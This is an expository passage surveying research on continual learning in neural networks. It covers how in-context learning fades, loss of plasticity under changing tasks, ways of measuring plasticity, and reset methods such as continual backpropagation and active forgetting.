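Yet the agents with the most varied training continued to improve on old tasks. At n = 256, success on the first set was 0.77 when the agent finished training on it and 0.93 after all ten sets, with no further training on the first. Seth and colleagues conclude that updates kept refining what the sets had in common while the agent stopped fitting what was particular to each new one. But better shared skill should have helped about as much on the tenth set as on the first, so the gap between 0.93 on the first and 0.81 on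 the tenth suggests that the network had also kept something specific to its earliest tasks. This fits their tentative explanation that features learned early in training bias everything learned later.

The researchers tried continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' method of resetting little-used units to counter plasticity loss. They also tried replaying old tasks, giving each set its own output layer, using a larger network, and using a transformer memory. None of these restored steady improvement at high diversity. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulator with randomly generated tasks. Most of these comparisons rest on three training runs each. The researchers also changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might still work.

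### How both results can be true

The two studies measure different kinds of learning. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues tested what a network with frozen weights could infer from its context, while Seth and colleagues measured how much an agent improved as training continued to change its weights. A network that is excellent at learning from context can still improve little with further training.

Specialisation also counts differently in the two experiments. Fitting the current tasks was the goal for the Banyan agents, but it was a failure for the regression networks because it left them unable to handle new tasks. More variety made the network specialise less in both cases. This may be a single tendency that counts as success in the regression test and as stagnation in the Banyan test.

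The problems also differ in what a learner can get from the context. Sixteen examples of a regression task contain nearly everything a learner needs, so a single method can work for every task. In Banyan, the recipe is hidden and a wrong combination ends the episode, so an agent that relied only on its memory of the current episode would have little chance to find the recipe by trial and error. The rules for combining objects stay the same across tasks, so it helps to store them in the weights.

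Banyan's small drop at each boundary is therefore not evidence of inner-loop learning, since the agent might just have a robust policy and a good stock of recipes. To test for inner-loop learning, Seth and colleagues could freeze the agent's weights at the end of each set and give it several attempts at the same new task, with and without its memory of earlier attempts. If memory improved later attempts more at n = 256 than at n = 16, the n = 256 agent would be better at learning in its context, even though it was worse at learning in its weights.

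How varied the training schedule should be depends on whether the system will be retrained later. A system deployed with frozen weights can gain from a very varied schedule, but one that engineers will keep retraining may need less variety at each stage, or at least a check that it can still master a new set of tasks.

### In-context learning can fade

A network that has learned to learn from its context may lose that ability if training continues. Some of the regression networks with slowly changing tasks moved briefly towards ridge regression early in training, then returned to memorising the current set of tasks.

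*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) documented this with handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters and a ninth to classify. Some of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels in its weights. To find out which it was doing, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each test sequence. Memorised labels no longer helped, so only a network that used its context could classify more than 50 per cent of the characters correctly.

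Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later declined, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier work with the same data had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy declined at about the same rate in deeper networks as in shallower ones. It declined more slowly with more classes, probably because each class appeared less often and was harder to memorise. A penalty on large weights may have prevented the decline altogether.

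In-context learning does not always disappear, and what replaces it can still depend on context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller transformer ended with a hybrid strategy. It used its weights to recall which label belonged to the character, but it could give that label only if the label appeared in the context. The hybrid reused much of the second-layer machinery that had supported in-context learning, while the first layer changed its role. When the researchers made the character in the context identical to the one in the question, in-context learning persisted. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a general rule that fits these cases, which is that in-context learning should fade when it ends up less accurate than what the network can store in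 its weights.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, connect fading to the number of tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from different numbers of Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them. With more, the networks first learned a general method. However, memorisation should eventually replace that method if the number of chains is below a second threshold, which the researchers estimate at around 7,000. The general method lasts indefinitely only above that threshold.

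The lower threshold exists because memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the general method takes about the same time to form however many there are. With enough chains, the general method forms first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, the lower threshold roughly doubled. The upper threshold appears to exist because a network of a given size can store and retrieve only a limited number of chains. Akkaya and colleagues had expected wide randomisation to produce learning in the robot hand because networks have limited capacity. These results support part of that reasoning, but also show that a network may generalise for a long time before it reaches that limit, and stop generalising once it does.

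*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for regression. Turnbull and Simon show mathematically, for a class of models simpler than transformers, that the general method is close to an unfinished version of the memorising one, so on this view a network that generalises has underfitted its training data. Training first captures the broad statistics of the task set, which are enough for something like ridge regression, and only later captures the finer irregularities that identify individual tasks.

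Their account implies that the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample has fewer irregularities. Turnbull and Simon tested this in transformers with 256 training tasks. With an ordinary random set, the network generalised and then memorised. When they adjusted the set to remove one irregularity, an excess of extreme values compared with a normal distribution, the network kept generalising to the end of training. A designer may therefore get more from a modest set of environments that covers the range evenly than from a larger one with gaps and clusters. However, nobody yet knows how to measure evenness for tasks much more complex than regression.

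Change during training ought to help preserve in-context learning, because it makes memorised answers go out of date. Earlier systems for learning from a few examples used an extreme form of this, shuffling the labels in every sequence so that there was nothing to memorise. But the slow-change regression runs suggest that a little change may not be enough. Because the training loss keeps falling while in-context learning fades, engineers need to test saved copies of the network throughout training, on tasks where the memorised answer is wrong.

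### One mechanism, several, or constant overwriting

The regression experiments allow only two outcomes: memorising the current tasks or learning a method for all of them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes a wider range of outcomes for language models whose training alternates between different objectives. It suggests that the outcome depends on whether the network can detect which phase of training it is in and how much the phases have in common.

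| | Phases easy to tell apart | Phases hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much in common | One general mechanism | One general mechanism |
| Little in common | A conditional policy: separate specialists, with something to choose between them | Constant overwriting, as each phase undoes part of the last |

Consider a robot that trains on grass and ice in turn. If the same cautious balance works on both, training should produce one general gait. If each surface needs its own gait and the robot has a camera, it can learn both and switch between them. Without a camera or any other evidence of the surface, it will relearn the grass gait in every grass phase and lose it in every ice phase. (A conditional policy also complicates safety tests, since behaviour in the test may not carry over to other conditions.)

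The post contains no experiments or mathematics, and readers raised several objections. One reader doubted that a conditional policy is a separate category, because a network that switches correctly between two specialists is also a single structure that works everywhere. The reply was that the categories can be nested. The regression results support both points. A network that memorises 32 slowly drifting tasks uses a conditional policy to pick the right one from its context, while training continually overwrites the 32 answers.

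The same reader asked why a network would learn to choose between specialists. If it trains on grass and then on ice, the grass gait is right throughout the first phase and the ice gait throughout the second, so training never rewards choosing between them. The phases have to overlap or alternate often enough that the network still has both gaits when it needs to pick one. The reader was told in reply that this was correct and that the proposal was meant to use alternating phases. This is an important limit on the scheme because many real schedules go through each stage only once.

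Another objection was that the scheme left out how fast the tasks change. The longer a network trains on one phase, the more likely it is to overwrite what it learned before. The reply agreed that speed matters but treated it as part of the pressure to share machinery, and the post now includes it there. Keeping speed separate seems more useful because an engineer can set it directly, and the regression experiments show that changing speed alone can change the outcome.

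In the discussion, one of the researchers behind *Temporal Task Diversity* matched the paper's two outcomes to the scheme, with ridge regression as the general mechanism and tracking the current tasks as constant overwriting. The researcher also questioned whether networks count the tasks in recent memory. If a memorised task changes only slightly, the network will probably correct its stored copy and lose the old one, so there may be no record of past tasks to count. The researcher suggested building a toy problem in which an experimenter could separately vary how much the phases share and how easily the network can tell them apart.

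## Checking whether repeated change makes a network harder to train

A long schedule of disruption depends on the outer loop continuing to work. If the robot needs a new gait after the environment's two-thousandth change, training must still be able to produce one. But ordinary networks often lose plasticity, and after a long series of changing tasks they may learn new ones less well than a network with fresh random weights. This loss of plasticity is the main evidence against the simple hypothesis that repeated change produces adaptable systems.

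Forgetting can look much like a loss of plasticity, because both lower the score. Further training distinguishes them. If a robot has forgotten how to walk on grass but relearns the gait with a little practice there, it has kept its plasticity. Learning can also stall without forgetting. The Banyan agents kept improving on old tasks while their progress on new ones levelled off.

### Thousands of image tasks

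Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) provided the classic demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They took 1,000 classes of 700 images each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained 250 times on the same 1,200 images, classified 200 new images of the same two classes, and moved on to another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Forgetting could not directly lower the score, because each test covered only the current pair.

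The networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had dropped substantially at every learning rate shown, to around or below that of a linear network, which cannot learn its own features. A 2023 preprint of this work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. At some learning rates accuracy rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have shown only the rise.

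A second experiment began with five classes of images and added five more at a time until there were 100. Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes, because adding classes makes the problem harder. The continually trained network did better up to 40 classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

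They also varied the rate of change, using images of handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Each run contained 48 million examples, and the scrambling changed after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million of them, so a run had 4,800, 480 or 48 tasks. Performance fell across tasks at all three rates.

### A walking robot that stops learning

Dohare and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment is closer to the walking robot. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, to a value between 0.02 and 2.00. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so each value lasted about 2,000 episodes or more, and the outer loop had to adjust to the change.

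If a network keeps its plasticity, its reward drops at each change and then recovers. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the robot did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Retuning the optimiser helped a great deal, but performance still declined over later changes. These results are averages over 100 runs. Adding a weight penalty and continually resetting little-used units largely prevented the decline.

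The robot also failed on a floor with constant friction. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps, which is where experiments of this kind usually stop, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. It had forgotten a good gait and could not relearn it, which showed that it had lost plasticity too. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) points out that the network's data changes even in a fixed environment, because an agent visits different states as its behaviour changes.

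### Five proposed causes

One proposed cause is inactive units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero and training cannot change the weights leading into it. Dohare and colleagues counted these units by running 2,000 images through the network before each task. On the scrambled digits, up to 25 per cent of units were inactive after 800 tasks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, 2023) also found that activity became sparser and that this contributed to shrinking gradients. But *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found the same loss in networks with leaky ReLU units, which still respond a little to negative input.

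The average absolute size of a network's weights also tends to grow during training. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. In Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a penalty on large weights kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks, so weight growth probably matters. On the scrambled digits, the penalty stopped the growth but reduced the loss of plasticity without eliminating it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network whose weight growth was limited but whose performance still deteriorated because the inputs to its units had shifted.

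Feature rank measures how many different things a layer's units represent. Researchers record the units' outputs for many examples in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which show how strongly the outputs vary along each independent direction. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. If one value makes up 97 per cent of the total and the other three 1 per cent each, the effective rank is only about 1.2, and most of the units are nearly redundant. Effective rank fell as Dohare and colleagues' networks lost plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether raising it would help. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of a small set of digits to create new tasks, and trained with a penalty that favoured high rank. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, the rank rose, but so did the error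 at the end of each task.

Another explanation involves curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. With a loss of ½λx² and a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1λ. Each step halves the distance to the minimum if the curvature λ is 5, but overshoots and doubles the distance if λ is 30. A real network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness.

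Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, compared gradient descent with a random walk that took steps of the same length. Sharpness on a new task increased in both cases, but the largest values grew significantly faster under gradient descent. Lewandowski and colleagues focus on the number of directions that have appreciable curvature when a new task begins. This number fell alongside plasticity in all their experiments, which makes it the most consistent of these measures, but this is still a correlation. Their remedy preserved curvature by keeping the distribution of the weights close to its starting point, which may also help in other ways.

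The remaining explanation is that the targets keep shifting. In reinforcement learning, the value function often learns from a target that combines the latest reward with the network's own estimate of future reward, so the target changes when the estimate does. Lyle and colleagues isolated this effect in a small problem where the agent's actions did not influence which images it received, so only the targets changed. Later versions of the network learned new tasks more slowly. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* adds that training on larger targets does more harm. But shifting targets cannot explain why language models lose plasticity when they train on an unchanging mixture of text, as described below.

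Lyle and colleagues also trained 128 agents under varied conditions and compared their plasticity with weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units. Each measure was positively correlated with plasticity in some problems and negatively in others. They conclude that none of the four is a cause, but the result supports only the weaker conclusion that none is the sole cause. Weight growth could harm one network and matter little in another that has a more serious problem.

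The list is probably also incomplete. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse in Dohare and colleagues' experiments without worsening inactive units, weight size or feature rank. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, 2024) still calls for prioritizing research into the mechanisms.

### Gradual change

Most of these experiments switched tasks in a single step. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tested whether the suddenness itself does harm. In one experiment, a network memorised random labels for 5,120 images of digits, and each new task gave the images new labels. The gradual version blended each old label into an even spread over all ten digits, and then blended that spread into the new label. A step size s set how much of the transition happened at once, so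 s = 1 was an abrupt switch and s = 0.02 spread the transition over 50 steps.

In another experiment, a small language model learned a series of ciphers. Liu and Mou moved gradually from one cipher to the next by mixing examples from both and increasing the share from the new one.

With abrupt switches, accuracy dropped significantly after 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on the ciphers. A step size of 0.5 reduced the decline, and a step size of 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect. Smaller steps also led to lower sharpness and fewer inactive units. The cipher result is especially useful because mixing examples leaves each label intact. Blending labels makes them less certain, which might help training for other reasons.

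Liu and Mou explain the result with a proof that gradient descent can follow a good solution if the loss changes a little at a time. The proof assumes that every new loss is a slightly transformed copy of the old one, so an equally good solution is always nearby. There may be no such solution nearby when the task really changes.

Gradual change may also only delay the problem. In a separate comparison on the digits, Liu and Mou observed a minor loss of plasticity after task 35 even with 50-step transitions. Dohare and colleagues had earlier trained networks with only five hidden units on a problem in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals. Over 3 million examples, the error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tried. The result may not carry over to larger networks, but it shows that slow change does not always prevent the problem.

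### Larger language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026) tests whether larger networks avoid the problem. The researchers trained transformers of eight sizes on 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from each of eight languages in turn: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. They repeated the cycle with fresh text, up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

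At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese faster, but this trend eventually reversed in every model. The table gives the estimated turning point in tasks, where each task is a 5-billion-token block of one language. Parameter counts exclude token embeddings.

| Parameters | Tasks before learning began to slow | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
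| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

The researchers fitted the formula T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269, where T is the number of tasks at the turning point and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations from eight points, two of which fit poorly, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

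The turning point came well before the model lost its earlier gains in learning speed. The 27-million-parameter model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly after about 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion to become as slow as it had been after the first cycle. The same model, trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, took 475 billion tokens to reach that point. The loss therefore occurred even without switching languages, though switching seems to have hastened it.

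None of the internal measurements tracked the decline reliably. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles after learning had begun to slow. The 12-million-parameter model kept deteriorating after its share of inactive units had stopped rising.

### What this means for abrupt shocks

Abrupt changes in the data used for successive weight updates probably speed up plasticity loss, but removing them will not always prevent it. That data can stay steady even when a robot's surroundings change. For example, if a simulator draws a new floor for every episode and each update averages over thousands of episodes, the mix of floors stays almost the same from one update to the next. The mix changes abruptly if the robot trains only on grass for a month and then only on ice.

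An engineer can therefore keep sudden changes within episodes, where they may reward inner-loop learning, and introduce new environments into the mixture gradually. The regression experiments of Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues partly worked this way, since only about 3 per cent of the training data changed when one of their 32 tasks jumped to a new value. But when tasks changed too slowly in those experiments, networks could keep memorising the current ones. A very gentle schedule may therefore preserve plasticity without producing an inner-loop learner.

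If a sudden shift in the mixture is unavoidable, the optimiser's settings need checking. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings, the first average responds much faster than the second. Suppose a steady gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger. After ten steps, the first average has grown about 65-fold but the square root of the second only about 10-fold, so the update is about 6.5 times its normal size. Lyle and colleagues found that this mismatch could quickly disable most of a network's units when labels changed. The retuning that helped Dohare and colleagues' walking robot made both averages respond at the same rate, which in this example would keep updates below their normal size.

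Plasticity loss also makes negative results harder to interpret. If a network fails to become adaptive under a harsh schedule, the schedule may not have rewarded adaptation, or the network may have become too hard to train before it could learn to adapt. Measuring plasticity during the run helps distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring plasticity during a run

Because no internal measurement is reliable on its own, the best test is to give the network something new to learn. Lyle and colleagues paused training every 5,000 steps, trained copies of the network on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, and then resumed the original run. They define plasticity as

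P(θ) = b − average final loss on the probe tasks,

where θ is the set of weights at the start of the probe and b is a fixed baseline. The change since the start of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), so b cancels out and a negative result means a loss of plasticity. A practical version of the test has five steps:

1. Choose a probe task that is absent from training and has little in common with it, and set a fixed number of training steps.
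2. At each checkpoint, copy the network and train the copy on the probe. Use the same optimiser settings each time and clear the optimiser's running averages.
3. Record the loss throughout, then discard the copy so that the probe does not affect the main run.
4. Train several fresh networks of the same design on the same probe.
5. Separately, test each checkpoint on an early training task without further training, to measure forgetting.

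For a robot, the probe can be a task of predicting random functions of recorded sensor readings. If the probe were adapting to a new floor, the robot might do poorly only because it explored badly and collected uninformative data.

The following numbers are invented. The fresh networks' final losses range from 0.17 to 0.23.

| Starting point | Average probe loss during training | Final probe loss | Success on first floor, without retraining |
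|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh networks | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |
| After 10 changes | 0.35 | 0.14 | 90% |
| After 50 changes | 0.45 | 0.20 | 50% |
| After 200 changes | 0.60 | 0.35 | 85% |

After 10 changes, earlier training helps the network learn the probe. After 50, most of that advantage has gone and the robot has forgotten much of how to walk on the first floor, but the network still learns about as well as a fresh one. After 200, the network has lost plasticity. Its final loss on the probe is 0.15 above the average for fresh networks and well outside their range, even though the robot walks well on the first floor again. Someone who tracked only success on old floors would have worried after 50 changes and missed the loss of plasticity after 200.

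Running the last probe for longer would show whether the network is still learning slowly or has stopped improving. If its loss reaches 0.20 after twice as many steps, it can still learn the task but needs more training. Lyle and colleagues found this pattern in the learning curves they examined, where the loss fell more slowly instead of levelling off early.

The average and final losses can also lead to different conclusions. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that the average includes the unavoidable errors at the start of a task, so it can suggest a loss of plasticity even when the network ends every task equally well. The result also depends on when the probe is run. In the language-model study, the smallest model's average loss on Vietnamese was 1.7 per cent higher after training on Russian than after English, a difference as large as some of the long-term changes the researchers wanted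 to detect. If a schedule repeats in cycles, the probes should therefore come at the same point in each cycle.

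## What periodic resets restore and what they select for

A full reset can restore a network's lost plasticity, but the network then learns only as well as a new network of the same design. Training can favour better learners over many resets only if something that helps learning survives each reset, and a full reset erases every weight. If a reset spares part of the network, that part keeps changing through each round of relearning, and training can come to favour a version of it that makes relearning easy.

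A full reset is useful only if something outside the weights survives. In reinforcement learning this is usually the replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that the algorithm trains on repeatedly.

### Resetting the agent and keeping its experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early data in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme demonstration, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

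The problem was in the networks, not the data they gathered. Another agent learned poorly when it made nine updates per environment step. But when Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings, the new agent's score rose quickly towards the maximum.

Their remedy is to reinitialise the agent's networks at regular intervals, keep the replay buffer and carry on training. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, they reset the networks completely every 200,000 steps. With an agent for Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, and resetting the whole network noticeably harmed performance. They suggest that much of the Atari agent's knowledge is in the earlier layers, which turn images into useful features.

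The benefit depended on how heavily the algorithm reused old data. The table gives SAC's average score over ten tasks, leaving out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the runs.

| Updates per environment step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the agent with resets scored lower, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. An agent with little primacy bias has little to gain from a reset and still has to relearn its behaviour. Resets therefore suit training runs that make many updates on scarce data, as is often done when the data comes from a physical robot.

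Two further experiments support the view that these resets are repairs. When the buffer was emptied at the same time as the last layers were reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch, so recovery depended on stored experience. And when Nikishin and colleagues reset the layers to their original random values, the agent did almost as well as with new ones. The benefit therefore did not come from drawing better weights.

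The Atari agent is a less clear case because its first four layers were never reset. Those layers may have become better at supporting a new last layer, but the experiments don't test this. One could test it by taking the early layers from a network trained with resets and from one trained equally long without them, attaching a new last layer to each, and training both on the same fixed data. If the early layers from the run with resets led to faster relearning, training with resets had made them better at supporting a new last layer.

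### Avoiding the drop after a reset

After a reset, an agent acts almost at random until it relearns. On a simulated running task where primacy bias caused no trouble, Nikishin and colleagues' agent recovered within a few thousand steps, but a physical robot would fall repeatedly during that time.

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this with AltNet, which uses two networks and one shared buffer. One network controls the robot while the other learns from the recorded experience. At fixed intervals the algorithm resets the network in control, and the other takes over. The reset network then learns for a full interval before it acts again. An earlier method with several networks also staggered its resets, but it let a newly reset network influence the robot's actions, and its scores still dropped.

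Maheshwari and colleagues measured average performance throughout training on four tasks, each with one or four updates per step. AltNet did about 38 per cent better than SAC without resets, 12 per cent better than ordinary resets and 6 per cent better than the earlier method with several networks. Its performance was nearly identical when they shrank its two networks to match the size of one ordinary SAC network, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. Their results also fit the pattern in the table above, as ordinary resets improved on SAC in all four tasks with four updates per step but in only two with one update.

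In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested resets on robots with noisy sensors and motors. Random errors should cancel out over a long run if the network gives all its data equal weight. A network that overfits its early data gives that data more weight, so early errors could have a lasting effect. If so, resets should help more as noise increases.

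As sensor noise increased, the advantage of resets grew on the two harder tasks, but resets gave no benefit on an easier running task. At the highest noise level on the humanoid task, agents with and without resets performed about equally badly. With noisy motors, resets still helped on average, but the advantage did not grow with the noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was that the agent's estimates of future reward became unstable, which resets could not fully prevent.

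### Shrinking weights and replacing units

Full resets discard useful skills along with faults, so other methods change the weights less. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied the common case where new data arrive after a network has trained. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached 74.4 per cent accuracy on new images, against 78.0 per cent for a network trained on the full dataset from the start. Both fitted their training images equally well, so the early training had reduced the network's ability to generalise.

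Their method, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight θ before training on the new data:

θ ← λθ + noise,

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple network with ReLU units and no constant terms, shrinking all the weights leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. Suppose a three-layer classifier gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent confidence in "cat". With λ = 0.5, each layer halves the scores, so they become 0.5 and 0.25. The network still prefers "cat", but with only 56 per cent confidence. Before shrinking, new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones and dominated the updates. Shrinking brought the two closer together, while the network still learned faster than a fresh one.

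*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) applies the method to a fixed dataset, using λ = 0.4 and adding fresh random weights multiplied by 0.1. The network keeps less than half of each weight, which is a large disturbance, though not a full reset.

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues used to reset little-used units, does the following in every layer after each training update:

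1. It updates a score for each unit, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights.
2. It protects recently replaced units for a fixed number of updates, such as 1,000.
3. From time to time, it picks the lowest-scoring unprotected unit, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

The score measures how much a unit contributes to the next layer. A unit with an output of 3 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.2 contributes 0.6. Another with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 4 contributes 2, so the first unit is more likely to be replaced despite its larger output. A replacement starts with outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives it a score of zero, so it needs protection from being replaced again immediately. One experiment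 replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

When Dohare and colleagues added image classes five at a time, shrink-and-perturb reduced the loss of plasticity and continual backpropagation eliminated it. They describe continual backpropagation as variation and selection among units, but it scores units by their contribution to the current task. A unit that is idle now and would be valuable on a later task may well be replaced. The method keeps a network trainable by supplying fresh units, but it does not select for units that would help with future learning.

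Replacing a whole unit is still an abrupt change. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, instead pull each unit part of the way back towards random weights, by a fraction

r = ρ × min(2 / (1 + e^(16(u − 1))), 1),

where ρ is the largest pull allowed and u is the unit's usefulness relative to its layer's average. They estimate usefulness from the size of the gradients on the unit's incoming weights. If ρ is 0.1, every unit of average usefulness or below moves 10 per cent of the way. A unit 10 per cent above average moves 3.4 per cent, and one 20 per cent above average moves only 0.8 per cent.

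They tested this on an ant-like robot for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. In 15 runs with their method, the robot never suffered a lasting collapse, defined as a fall of at least 8,000 points that persisted for 4 million steps. Their method also had no collapses with a threshold of 4,000 points, while every method that replaced whole units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. These included continual backpropagation, which had largely preserved plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' version of the problem. The two versions use different simulators, rewards and dynamics. Two of the older methods also had no collapses with a threshold of 10,000 points, but a robot that never scores highly cannot lose that many points.

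### When part of the network survives

A language model begins with an embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The rest of the network, called the body, processes those lists. Engineers can move a model from English to Thai by freezing the body and training new embeddings on Thai text. This normally takes a lot of text, because the body was trained with only one set of embeddings.

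In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) prepared the body for this change during its original training. They trained a 12-layer model on English for 125,000 updates and replaced its embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 updates. They also restarted the optimiser's averages and learning-rate schedule for the embeddings, but never reset the body. The loss jumped after each reset, then fell as the model relearned English words.

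The reason this affects the body is that the body also trains during every recovery. Let b be the body's weights and eₜ the embeddings t updates after a reset. Over one cycle, training pushes b to reduce roughly

L(b, e₀) + L(b, e₁) + … + L(b, e₉₉₉),

where L is the loss. A body that depends on one exact set of embeddings does badly for much of each cycle. A body that can work with many half-learned sets does better, and since it survives the reset, improvements of this kind can build up over more than a hundred cycles.

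This resembles meta-learning, and especially MAML, the method whose inner loop is gradient descent. But MAML also takes account of how the starting weights influence the learning that follows. If e is the set of embeddings at the end of a cycle, the full effect of a change in the body on the final loss is

dL/db = ∂L/∂b + (∂L/∂e)(de/db).

The second term accounts for how the body affected the embeddings' learning. Active forgetting uses only the first term, which adjusts the body to suit the current embeddings. It therefore favours easy relearning indirectly and needs much less computation.

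In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) directly compared resets with meta-learning in image classifiers. They reset connections only in the last layer. After training, they attached a new last layer and trained only that layer on unfamiliar classes, one image at a time. One of their training methods simulated this sequential learning by alternating between a run of images from a single class and a mixed batch. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, on new images of the unfamiliar classes.

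| Training method | Characters, no resets | Characters, resets | Photographs, no resets | Photographs, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixed batches | 42.0 | 56.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Alternating | 42.6 | 57.0 | 22.0 | 30.2 |
| Alternating, with the second term | 42.2 | 67.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |

On handwritten characters, resets helped more than the compute-heavy second term, which helped only when combined with resets. On photographs, resets alone added one percentage point to a score close to the 5 per cent expected from guessing among 20 classes. They helped much more when training also included practice at learning one class at a time. Frati and colleagues also found that accuracy on the original classes poorly predicted accuracy on new ones, which is another reason to test relearning directly.

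### How narrow the gain is

Chen and colleagues tested their model on XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in many languages. The model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gives about 33 per cent accuracy. They trained new embeddings on 5 million tokens of each language and trained the body on the task in English, then combined the two.

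| Language | Standard training | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| Arabic | 41.2 | 59.5 |
| German | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| Average of 14 languages | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| English | 86.1 | 85.1 |

Active forgetting helped most with languages that differ most from English, but it lowered the score for Vietnamese. It also made learning faster. After 5,000 updates to the new embeddings, the average score was 57.8 per cent with active forgetting and 37.2 per cent without it. The English score was one percentage point lower with active forgetting.

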